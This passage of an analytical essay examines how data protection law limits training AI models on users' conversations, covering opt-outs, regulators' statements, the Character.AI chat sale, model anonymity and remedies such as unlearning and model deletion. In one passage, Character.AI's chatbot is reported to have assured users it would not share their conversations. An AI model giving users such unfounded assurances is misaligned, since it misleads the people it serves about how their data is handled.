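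A company in this position can still rely on legitimate interests. *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, from the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, identifies that as the relevant basis. The company then has to show that it needs real conversations and that its users' interests don't outweigh its own. An easy opt-out helps with the second point, as it did for Meta in Cologne, and is more generous than the right to object in Article 21 because the user doesn't have to give a reason.

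Many people never change a default, so a company that has to ask users to opt in will probably train on far fewer conversations than one that lets them opt out.

Under Anthropic's published terms, what happens to the man's conversation depends on his settings and on what he does in the chat:

| Situation | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Training setting on, new or resumed chat | Yes, with data kept for up to five years |
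| Training setting off | No, subject to the exceptions below |
| Setting off, but the company flags the chat for safety review | Yes, for certain safety purposes |
| Setting off, but the user reports the chat, for example with the feedback button | Yes |
| Incognito chat | No, even with the setting on |
| Document in a connected app, such as Google Drive | No, unless someone copies it into the chat |
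| Chat the user has deleted | Not in future training |
| Business, government or education account | Separate commercial terms apply |

The last row reflects a legal difference as well as a commercial one. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions that the company acts as a processor for some of its commercial users' data. A processor can't simply decide to train on its client's data for its own benefit. Consumers have no processor contract with the company and depend on the privacy settings.

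### When the opt-out does not apply

Two of the exceptions in the table bear directly on a model's dispositions, and one of them is feedback. According to the clause that ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic will use material that a user has explicitly reported, such as through its feedback tools, even if the user has opted out of training. ConductAtlas finds that the policy in force since 8 July 2026 keeps such exceptions. The man could therefore switch training off, click a thumbs up a week later and make that conversation available for training.

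This is defensible for the rating. Someone who presses a feedback button expects the company to use his feedback. It is less clear that he expects it to use the conversation he rated as well, which might be about his brother's debts. A short notice beside the button would make this clear, and a company that shows one when he clicks is in a much stronger position than one that relies on a privacy policy he may have read years ago.

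The other exception is safety review. Whatever the user's setting, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research. The first two purposes are well justified. A service that people can use for fraud needs to detect fraud, and the link between providing the service and detecting fraud is about as concrete as the one between Digi's test database and its subscriber records. People who abuse the service would also have the most reason to opt out of abuse detection, and theirs are the conversations the company most needs to study. Safety research is a broader purpose. In the EU, the company would have to show that a particular project has the features of genuine research, such as openness and a public aim, before it could rely on the presumption of compatibility.

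Flagged conversations are unlikely to be typical. A filter meant to detect danger will also flag people describing their own suicidal thoughts or an abusive partner. Training on those conversations could influence the model's limits, including when it refuses to discuss something and when it suggests that a person seek help. The exception may therefore give the company access to some of its users' most sensitive conversations, on subjects where a model's dispositions matter most. A European regulator should at least expect the company to separate training a filter from training the chatbot, because filter training is much closer to the reason for the review.

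### The brother, and other people in the conversation

The man can opt out, but his brother can't, because the brother has no account and doesn't know the conversation exists. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the man did nothing wrong by describing his brother's finances to a chatbot. The exemption doesn't cover the company, which needs a legal basis for the brother's data as well as the man's.

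In September 2025, Anthropic renamed its notice about model training as a separate privacy policy for non-users. The earlier notice explained how the company might incidentally process their data and what rights they have. This is some help, but the brother would think to read it only if he already suspected that he appeared in a conversation. The company also says that it filters or obfuscates sensitive data. This protects him better, and the company loses little by doing it, because a model can learn how to turn down a relative kindly without knowing who the relative is.

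Health data raise a more serious problem. If the teacher had told a chatbot about her depression instead of posting on a forum, the company would need an exception under Article 9 to train on the conversation, and it could not argue that she had made her illness public. Explicit consent would work, but leaving a switch on does not count. A developer might argue that health data turn up in its chats only incidentally, an argument the EDPB allows in some circumstances for scraping. That argument is weak for a company that knows people use its chatbot for intimate advice. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

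So her private conversation may be harder to use lawfully than her public post.

### The FTC's warning about quiet changes

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which include breaking promises about privacy. In a blog post of 13 February 2024 (cited in Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law*, 2024), the FTC warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

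The post cites two earlier cases. In 2004 the agency charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, with changing its privacy policy to allow it to share customers' data with third parties, without notifying customers or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company. Both cases were about sharing data with others, so neither establishes that training a company's own model on old data is unlawful. But the agency concludes from these cases that a company cannot collect data under one set of commitments and then unilaterally abandon them, and that principle would also cover training.

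This comes close to purpose limitation, except that it holds the company to its promises rather than to a specified purpose. A company whose terms said from the start that it could use conversations for anything would break no promise by training on them, but under the GDPR it would have failed to specify a purpose. State law can fill part of this gap. California's ban on incompatible uses rarely affects public posts, but it does apply to private chats.

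Anthropic's 2025 change was public and, for most conversations, not retroactive, so it seems consistent with the warning in the FTC's blog post. Older messages in resumed chats are the most likely exception. The post's influence on the industry is hard to judge. VentureBeat said at the time that the warning was late, since Google had already updated its policy in July 2023. The post also creates no new legal duty, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case.

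### The Irish statement on private communications

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went further than any of these in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). AI agents are models that carry out tasks in other software on a person's behalf. To book a trip or answer a message, an agent may need access to the person's email and direct messages. The Commission says this gives agents access, on an unprecedented scale, to some of the most private data about people. This access also affects everyone who has written to the user, most of whom are unlikely to know that an agent is reading their messages.

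Several companies had planned to train their models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. They committed not to after what the Commission calls extensive engagement over recent weeks. The Commission told them that such training would seriously invade the privacy of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. It says it will work to ensure they keep their commitments and will take further action where necessary. It did not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge* also notes, but they are global technology firms for which Ireland is the lead authority in the EU.

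The Commission takes a less absolute position on special category data. It says that connecting an agent to a health app creates significant risks, and that companies may not train on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have committed not to train on it, but discussions on this and other issues continue. The Commission also reminds people that they can opt out of AI training and encourages them to look up how.

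The Commission doesn't say which article of the GDPR the training would break, but purpose limitation would be a good basis for the objection. A man who connects his email so that an agent can find a flight confirmation has shared it for that task, and training next year's model is a different purpose that isn't closely linked to it. His sister, who wrote some of those emails, had no dealings with the company. The balancing test leads to the same result, because neither of them would reasonably expect the training. Consent would not easily solve the problem, since the man can't consent for his sister. The presence of non-users' data is probably why the Commission did not treat an opt-out as enough here, even though it recommends one elsewhere.

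It is less clear what counts as a private communication. The statement's examples are email and direct messaging, and its reminder about opting out implies that companies may still train on some of what their users provide. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot therefore seems to fall outside the categorical part of the statement. But people often paste someone else's message into a chat and ask how to answer it. According to Anthropic's help page, the company doesn't train on raw content from a connected service but may train on content copied directly into the conversation. The message is equally private either way, and its sender has no say in either case. A company that takes the Commission's reasoning seriously would also remove pasted messages, though software will have trouble recognizing all of them.

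The statement has limited legal force because it came from informal supervision, like the Commission's with Meta, and not from a formal decision. Outsiders can't check what the companies agreed to. Still, it addresses part of noyb's fear that the EU's proposed AI provision would open decades of private chats to developers. The authority that supervises many of the largest companies has now said that training on private communications is unlawful under current law, although it could face new arguments if the law changes.

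### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A company that has kept its promises can also go bankrupt and sell its users' conversations. Character.AI ran a service on which people talk to invented characters. It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale, including its users' conversations.

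The company's promises were unclear. Its privacy policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" because it also suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories. Smalley reports that when users asked, the chatbot told them it would not share their conversations without explicit permission. The chatbot was probably just producing a plausible answer, but many users would have had no reason to doubt it.

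The main bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed the day before Character.AI selected it, and its backer later turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes its contract with Character.AI, signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's privacy assurances expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for afterwards. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier template for the contract left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested.

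On 24 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the sale. Constantin (2026) describes their objection in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. It included users' chats, profiles and IP addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to people it flagged. Some chats were sexually explicit, and in others users discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists or doctors. The attorneys general said that the deal did not limit what the buyer could do with the data, and that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honor deletion requests.

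The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, as North Carolina's attorney general announced and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reported. The auction then went ahead, and the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform, including its AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million for certain other assets, including a license to some of the intellectual property. Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not be transferred. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is planned for 7 and 8 December.

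The company's description contains a reasonable purpose limit. Someone who returns to the service in January to continue a conversation is getting what they signed up for, and it makes little difference to them who owns the servers. Training a new model on the same conversations would go beyond that purpose, particularly if the buyer wanted to learn what keeps people talking for two hours a day. A model fine-tuned to keep people talking could become the kind of companion the attorneys general are worried about. The contract of 16 November did not rule this out. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, but a statement in a press release is much weaker than a term of the sale.

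The judge could make the company's description a condition of the sale, letting the buyer use existing chats only to run the service and requiring users' consent for anything else. The court would then be imposing purpose limitation in a country where no general law requires it. The exclusion of minors' data suggests that pressure from the attorneys general had some effect, since minors' accounts were among those they had objected to selling. For adults' data, it is now largely up to the bankruptcy court to decide how far the original purpose binds the new owner.

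## Whether the limit follows the data into the trained model

The buyer of Character.AI's platform would get the company's AI models as well as its users' chats. The bankruptcy court can restrict what the buyer does with the stored chats, but deleting a chat doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. Training turns text into weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine what a model writes. In Europe, purpose limitation applies to the weights only if they count as personal data. In the United States, the FTC has made several companies agree to destroy models built from data they should not have used.

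### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information that isn't personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB explained how authorities should apply this rule to AI models. It said that some models can't be anonymous because of what they are for, such as a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice, or a model designed to answer questions about particular people with personal data from its training.

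Other models may still have "absorbed" personal data without anyone intending it. Someone who has the weights might extract the data directly, and someone with only chatbot access might obtain it by asking, deliberately or by accident. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of both is insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can access.

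The developer has to prove its claim. Authorities should look at which sources it chose, what it filtered out, how it trained the model and which attacks it tested. If the documents don't show that the measures worked, they can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB adds that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test.

Among training methods, the EDPB singles out differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the effect of any one person's data. Let A be the training method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A is ε-differentially private if, for any set M of possible models, P(A(D) ∈ M) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ M). If ε is 0.1, including the teacher's post about her depression can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. A model trained this way could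 still learn a great deal from thousands of people who write as she does, because the method keeps patterns that many people share.

Most general-purpose chatbots are probably not anonymous in the EDPB's sense, however careful their developers are with private individuals. Developers want these chatbots to give facts about living politicians and athletes, which the chatbots learn from personal data, and the EDPB's standard has no exception for famous people.

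### Three scenarios for unlawful training

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB what happens to a model if its developer trained it on personal data unlawfully. Suppose a developer trained on the teacher's support forum without a valid legal basis. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

In scenario 1, a developer unlawfully trains a model that retains personal data, then operates it in a chatbot. If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, the developer can't keep processing them in the chatbot. Without such an order, authorities must decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to operate the chatbot, the balancing of interests must take the unlawful training into account, partly because people may not expect the use to continue.

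In scenario 2, the model retains personal data and a different company deploys it. That company should first check whether the developer trained the model lawfully, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check should be. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive.

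In scenario 3, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. If operating the model then involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it. If users later type personal data into the chatbot, the GDPR covers those data, but the unlawful training still does not affect whether processing them is lawful.

A developer can therefore lawfully keep a disposition that came from illegally used data. If nobody can extract any of the forum's posts from the model, the developer may keep using it, whether the posts made it patient or brusque with people who are depressed.

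An authority can still act against the original training, and the EDPB's list of possible measures includes erasing the model. The opinion does not rule out erasing a model that has since become anonymous, although this would be harder to justify as proportionate. The scenarios cover only training that lacked a legal basis, not training that breached purpose limitation. The result should be the same, because scenario 3 relies on the GDPR not applying to anonymous information.

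### The Hamburg view

The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper published five months before the EDPB's opinion, goes much further than the opinion. It holds that language models store no personal data, so keeping one on a server is not processing. On this view, people can ask a company to correct or erase its chatbot's output about them, but they have no rights over the model itself. A company that deploys someone else's model is also not responsible for how the developer trained it, which would make the checks in scenario 2 unnecessary.

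The Hamburg DPA's technical argument is that a model doesn't store the sentences it is trained on. A model splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. The DPA also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can turn the weights back into the complete training text.

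The Hamburg DPA argues that the Court of Justice has applied the term "personal data" to things like IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, whose function is to point to a particular person or that person's property. A fragment like "ller" has no such function. The Hamburg DPA knows that researchers have made models reproduce training data, but it thinks such attacks take disproportionate effort and may be illegal, in which case the Court's test would disregard them. It also cites Denmark's regulator, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report.

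The argument from fragments proves too much, because it would also exempt ordinary text files. A text file consists of bytes, none of which identifies anyone, but a file containing a patient's diagnosis is still personal data. The test should be whether the whole sequence can be recovered. The probability that a model produces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Suppose someone prompts a model with the opening words of the teacher's post, leaving 50 tokens to produce. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the rest about 60% of the time. If it gives each a probability of 0.2, the chance is about 1 in 10^35. Both models hold only relationships between fragments, but as far as the teacher is concerned, the first one contains her post.

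Other German regulators have not followed Hamburg. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, that state's regulator noted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable even from data coded as numbers, so providers must assess whether outsiders can obtain personal data as output. When the federal regulator opened a consultation on AI models, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025). The EDPB's opinion also contradicts Hamburg's position, stating that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

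*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It would judge from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and can see the output whether a model contains personal data. The same weights could therefore be personal data for one company but not for another.

### The 2026 guidelines on anonymization

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July, apply a similar idea to data in general. Under the draft, information can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on what each can do to identify people. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 30 October.

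The draft weakens both of Hamburg's practical arguments. On effort, the EDPB thinks that time and cost will not generally prevent people from using existing techniques to identify individuals, and that AI agents will probably make these techniques cheaper. The Hamburg DPA had mentioned an attack whose queries cost only $200, but objected that this figure left out the expertise required and the comparison with terabytes of training data. An AI agent can now supply much of that expertise. On legality, the EDPB agrees that people usually obey the law, but an organization can't rely on this if evidence shows that the prohibition doesn't deter the people concerned. Depending on the circumstances, those people may include cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies.

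Anonymous data can also become personal again if better techniques make identification likely enough, and whoever processes them must then comply with the GDPR. The permission a developer has under scenario 3 could therefore lapse while the model is still in use.

The draft also offers a way to tell a fact about a person from a general pattern. It compares the result of processing a dataset with the result of processing the same dataset without John Smith's records. If someone can infer the same thing about Smith from both results, the inference comes from what is true of people in general. If the inference works only when his records are included, the result contains information about him. In a simple example from the EDPB, someone reads that green is a popular color and guesses that Connor likes green. The guess is personal data about Connor, but the statement about green is not.

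This test can also be applied to dispositions, though it was not written for them. Suppose one model is trained with the teacher's post and another without it. If only the model trained with the post can reveal to a stranger that a teacher in her town is hiding her depression, that model contains the teacher's personal data. If both models are equally patient with people who are depressed, their patience is not information about the teacher. Since one post hardly affects what a model learns in pretraining, a model's character will almost never be anyone's personal data.

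The exception is a model built to resemble one person. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on a man's messages so that it argues, jokes and forgives as he does. In that case, the chatbot's dispositions are information about him, because the resemblance disappears when the company removes his data.

Under both the Hamburg DPA's and the EDPB's views, a model's general tendencies, such as patience or flattery, are not personal data. The Hamburg DPA thinks nothing in a language model is personal data, while the EDPB counts only information that someone can connect to a person.

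The disagreement still matters indirectly to a model's character. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If it fails for some people and the organization doesn't handle their data separately, the whole dataset counts as personal. If the same rule applies to weights, which nobody can neatly divide by person, then one memorized phone number could bring the entire model, including its character, under the GDPR. The developer can take the character back outside the GDPR by removing the phone number.

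### What each remedy would remove

The EDPB says that when an authority finds that a developer broke the law, it can impose measures such as a fine, a temporary limit on processing, or erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure has to be proportionate, given the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. The authority can also consider whether the developer could remedy the breach by retraining the model.

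Deleting the dataset stops the developer from training another model on it but does not change a model already trained on it. Both the fact that the teacher is depressed and any disposition learned from her forum would remain in that model.

An output filter blocks chatbot answers that contain, for instance, a private person's address. The address remains in the model's weights, which is why the EDPB notes that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. A developer could also filter out insults, but the model would still tend to produce them, and they would reach users again if someone switched the filter off.

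In unlearning, the developer tries to change the weights themselves. The simplest version reverses the usual training objective on the unwanted passage, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it, while also training the model on other text to preserve its general abilities. The EDPB suggests letting people report that a model has memorized their data and show how to make the model reproduce it, so that the developer can try unlearning and check the result.

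The usual standard for successful unlearning is that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. By that standard, perfect unlearning of the teacher's post would leave the model's dispositions almost unchanged. To change a disposition, the developer would have to make the model unlearn a whole category, such as everything people have written about their own depression. That category would include millions of passages that overlap with novels, medical advice and song lyrics.

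Even for a single fact, unlearning is not yet an accepted way to erase data. The EDPB lists it only among the measures that can reduce a developer's impact on people, and says that methods applied after training "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". A developer could prove that the fact is gone by training a second model without the data and comparing the two, but developers use unlearning to avoid that expense. Otherwise, the developer has to test for the fact by attacking the model, and a failed attack may only mean that the information is well hidden.

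The Hamburg DPA doubts that anyone can adjust particular weights without endangering the whole model. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic strengthened one pattern of activity inside a chatbot, whose answers then began to revolve around the Golden Gate Bridge. But the experiment also shows that researchers can find a pattern and strengthen it. In a later experiment on emergent misalignment, blocking a set of patterns during fine-tuning greatly reduced a model's misaligned answers. A developer may therefore be able to change a disposition directly, without knowing which training data produced it. Data protection law gives the developer no reason to do so, because the disposition isn't personal data.

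Retraining from scratch without the disputed data is the most reliable way to remove a fact while keeping a usable product, provided the remaining data doesn't repeat it. The model's dispositions will probably come back, because it will learn much the same ones from the remaining text. They would change if the developer had to leave out an entire kind of writing, as when Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI. A developer can also undermine the remedy by training the new model on the old one's answers. Cloud and colleagues showed that this can pass traits between related models even when the answers look unrelated to those traits.

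Deleting the model removes both the facts and the dispositions, but only from the copies the company controls. If the company then trains a replacement on similar, lawfully obtained data, the replacement is likely to have a similar character. The lasting effect is that the company loses the money and time it spent on training, which gives other companies a reason to check their data first.

### US orders to destroy models

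The FTC has used this last remedy several times. It reasoned that the companies should not profit from data they obtained wrongfully, so it did not have to show that anyone could extract personal data from the models.

Everalbum, the first of these companies, ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, the company used people's uploads to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses under another name. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled people about facial recognition in the app and had kept the photographs of users who closed their accounts. The settlement, which became final in May 2021, required the company to delete those photographs and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. Although the case was formally about deception, this looks very much like enforcement of purpose limitation,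 since people had uploaded photographs to store them and the company used them to build a different product.

In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The settlement required them to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's note, points out that nobody had alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithms on the data. The firm thought that destroying algorithms might become a standard settlement term, whether or not a company had trained any.

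In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar order over facial recognition in its stores. The FTC required it to delete the images it had collected for the system and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The third-party requirement matters because a model is easy to copy.

The agency has since become more reluctant to order deletion. On 30 March 2026, it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group. OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photographs to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the order forbids the companies from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and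 Whitford, 2026) reports that the order did not require anyone to delete anything. It quotes Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, who said, also on 30 March, that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out.

Clarifai deleted the photographs anyway, along with the models it had trained on them, and certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai did not disclose how long it had operated the models, and nobody knows whether other models derived from them survive. Deletion after up to twelve years can't undo much of what the company gained.

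None of these four cases involved a language model. A facial recognition system usually has one function, and a company can identify the photographs used to train it. If a court ordered the destruction of a general-purpose chatbot because its training data included one unlawfully collected forum, it would destroy a product that owed almost nothing to that forum. The FTC's approach would be easier to apply to a fine-tuned version, because the developer could delete the version trained on conversations it should not have used and go back to the one before it. That would remove the disposition the model had learned from those conversations, with a tolerable loss to the developer.

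### Purpose limitation for models

Some scholars think the law should limit the use of a model whether or not it contains personal data. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the GDPR has a gap because purpose limitation no longer applies once training data is anonymized, and training a model can have the same effect. They also consider the existing rule "rather toothless", because companies judge for themselves whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, and regulators seldom enforce the rule.

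In their main example, researchers at a public university hospital want to diagnose psychiatric illness from people's voices. Patients volunteer recordings and medical records to improve treatment, and the researchers anonymize both the dataset and the resulting model. The model can estimate from a voice recording whether someone has depression or an anxiety disorder. The hospital sells it to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline to help decide what to charge applicants. An employer could use the same model on recorded job interviews, and the authors warn that applicants may face such hidden health screening.

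The GDPR still applies when an insurer uses a model to analyze a particular caller's voice. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this protection is too weak, because people who need insurance or a job will consent to almost anything the application requires. They want legal protection to start earlier, when the model is transferred.

They propose two rules. Under the rule for models, a company may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Under the rule for datasets, anyone who trains a model must be able to prove the purposes for which the data was originally collected, even if it is now anonymous, and must limit the model to those purposes. The hospital's model could therefore be used to diagnose patients but not to price insurance, and the insurer could not get around this by buying the recordings and training its own model.

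They give three reasons. Patients who volunteered their data would feel betrayed if it helped an insurer turn people away, and fewer might volunteer in future. Whoever holds the model has the power to learn something intimate about nearly anyone, even before using it. And a patient's decision to take part affects the privacy of everyone with a similar voice, but most of the people harmed aren't in the dataset, so the patients' data protection rights can't help them.

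They disagree with the EDPB here. In one example in the 2026 draft, a bank learns from anonymized records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay loans, and uses this to rate an applicant who was never in the records. The EDPB argues that the records can stay anonymous because the inference about the applicant comes from a general pattern. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think the law should control that general pattern.

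Of the proposals discussed here, theirs therefore comes closest to a purpose limit on learned behavior. It would control where the hospital's model could apply its learned tendencies, without dictating what the model should value. Suppose a charity fine-tunes a chatbot on conversations from its crisis line so that it keeps distressed people talking until help arrives. Under this rule, a company that runs a companion app could not buy the chatbot and use the same skill to keep lonely people on its platform.

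### Whether it could work for general-purpose models

The hospital's model has one source and one purpose, but a general-purpose model has millions of sources, which creates a problem for the rule as the paper defines it. If source i was collected for a set of purposes P_i, the model may serve only the purposes that all its sources share, P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ … ∩ P_n. Each new source can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A depression forum and a forum about growing tomatoes probably have no specific purpose in common, so a model trained on both could not lawfully be used for anything.

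A developer could avoid the limit by arguing that it collected all the pages itself, for the single purpose of training a general-purpose model. This is the reset reading of the GDPR again, and it would allow nearly every use of the model, including insurance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would presumably reject the argument, because they want developers to trace data back to its original purpose. But they need to explain how a developer could do this for pages collected from the web.

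Elsewhere they speak of "compatible" purposes, a looser standard, and they propose a more practical plan for large models. Before training, a developer would have to assess how others might misuse the model, including in ways the developer does not intend. If any of these uses were high-risk, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. Anyone wanting to publish the weights of such a model would need a regulator's permission, and the regulator could instead require the developer to keep the weights and let others use the model only through the developer's servers. They expect registration to be normal for exceptionally large models and for those built into office software.

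This plan could work, but it is closer to a licensing system than to purpose limitation. It depends on how dangerous the model's possible uses are, and very little on why the teacher wrote her post. A version closer to purpose limitation would list forbidden purposes. For example, a developer that trained a model on health forums might have to forbid customers from using it to infer people's illnesses for insurance or hiring, and the ban would apply to every copy and fine-tuned version. The developer would only need to identify the few uses that clearly conflict with why some of the data was shared, rather than find a purpose common to all its sources.

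### Objections to the proposal

The most serious objection is that the rule depends on the history of the data, while the harm depends on how the model is used. An insurer could openly collect voice recordings for pricing insurance and use them to train its own depression detector. It would satisfy both definitions, but its customers would be no better off than if it had bought the hospital's model. A law forbidding insurers and employers to infer mental illness from people's voices would cover both cases without anyone having to investigate where the training data came from. But such a ban would not protect the patients' trust, and legislators would have to foresee each harmful use, so the two approaches work better together than as alternatives.

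The rule would also block some good reuses. A model trained to detect depression might help a crisis line decide which calls to answer first, and researchers often find that a model built for one disease is useful for another. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example of a purpose, "medical care", is broad enough to allow both, but it might also cover a private clinic that uses the model to turn away expensive patients. Deciding how specific a purpose has to be is as hard for models as it is for data.

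Enforcement is another difficulty. The authors complain that regulators fail to enforce the GDPR, yet their proposal would give much the same regulators many more models to supervise, and the anonymous datasets behind them. Someone who downloads a model's weights can use them in private, and nobody can recall the copies. The authors would therefore let regulators keep the most dangerous models off the open web, but this would also prevent independent researchers from examining the weights as freely as they can now.

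Proponents of the rule reply to the general worry about innovation by arguing that it would make people more willing to share data. This is plausible for patients, who decide whether to take part in a study and would want to know where the results might end up. It is much less plausible for data from the web, because nobody asked the people who posted there for permission to use their posts.

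## What compliance removes from the data, and what it leaves

Data protection law can do little to change a model's dispositions after training, so most of its influence has to come from the text that developers leave out beforehand. Researchers have measured part of this effect because website owners state their objections to crawlers in robots.txt files, which anyone can download and count. There is no similar record of objections from the people who wrote the pages.

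### How much text the opt-outs remove

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited websites' restrictions on crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues report in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) that the restrictions in force by April 2024 covered 5% to 7% of the tokens in three major web corpora.

Most of these restrictions were new. Fan and colleagues traced the robots.txt files of 20 heavily affected websites. Some had blocked ByteDance's crawler as early as 2021, but blocks on OpenAI's crawler began in mid-2023, and blocks on other large technology companies' crawlers followed by mid-2024. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counted 143 crawlers that websites had newly banned since November 2022, and 71 domains that blocked every crawler.

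In January 2025, opt-outs covered 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the corpus that Fan and colleagues used. Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities, was designed to respect such opt-outs. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that doing so removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of their text in other languages. They applied the January 2025 opt-outs to everything crawled since 2013, so they also removed pages that a crawler had copied before the owner objected.

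These losses are small partly because Apertus treats a missing robots.txt file as permission. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that excluding the domains known to object removes about 2% of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Keeping only the domains in their database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. Requiring a positive sign of permission would therefore change the corpus far more than opt-outs have so far.

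### What a model loses

Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with and without the websites that had opted out. Across ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the filtered model 42.8%. The filtered model did five points better on one test, probably by chance, so small differences in either direction mean little. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%.

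The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, on false claims written to fool language models, and on medicine. When the researchers took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and added the medical publishers' data back for the last stretch of training, its score on biomedical research questions rose from 61.4% to 63.0%.

The losses are small partly because text from an excluded website often remains in the data as copies from other sites. The share of documents containing a 50-token passage that also appears in the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after filtering, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. The teacher's post about her depression would also remain if another website had copied it from the forum.

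None of these tests measured values. The closest was a set of commonsense questions about social situations, on which the two models scored 40.4% and 41.5%, but a model can answer those correctly without being kind. The study shows that a developer can honor today's opt-outs with little loss of general knowledge, at least in a small model, but it did not test whether the filtered model would treat people differently.

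### A model built to comply

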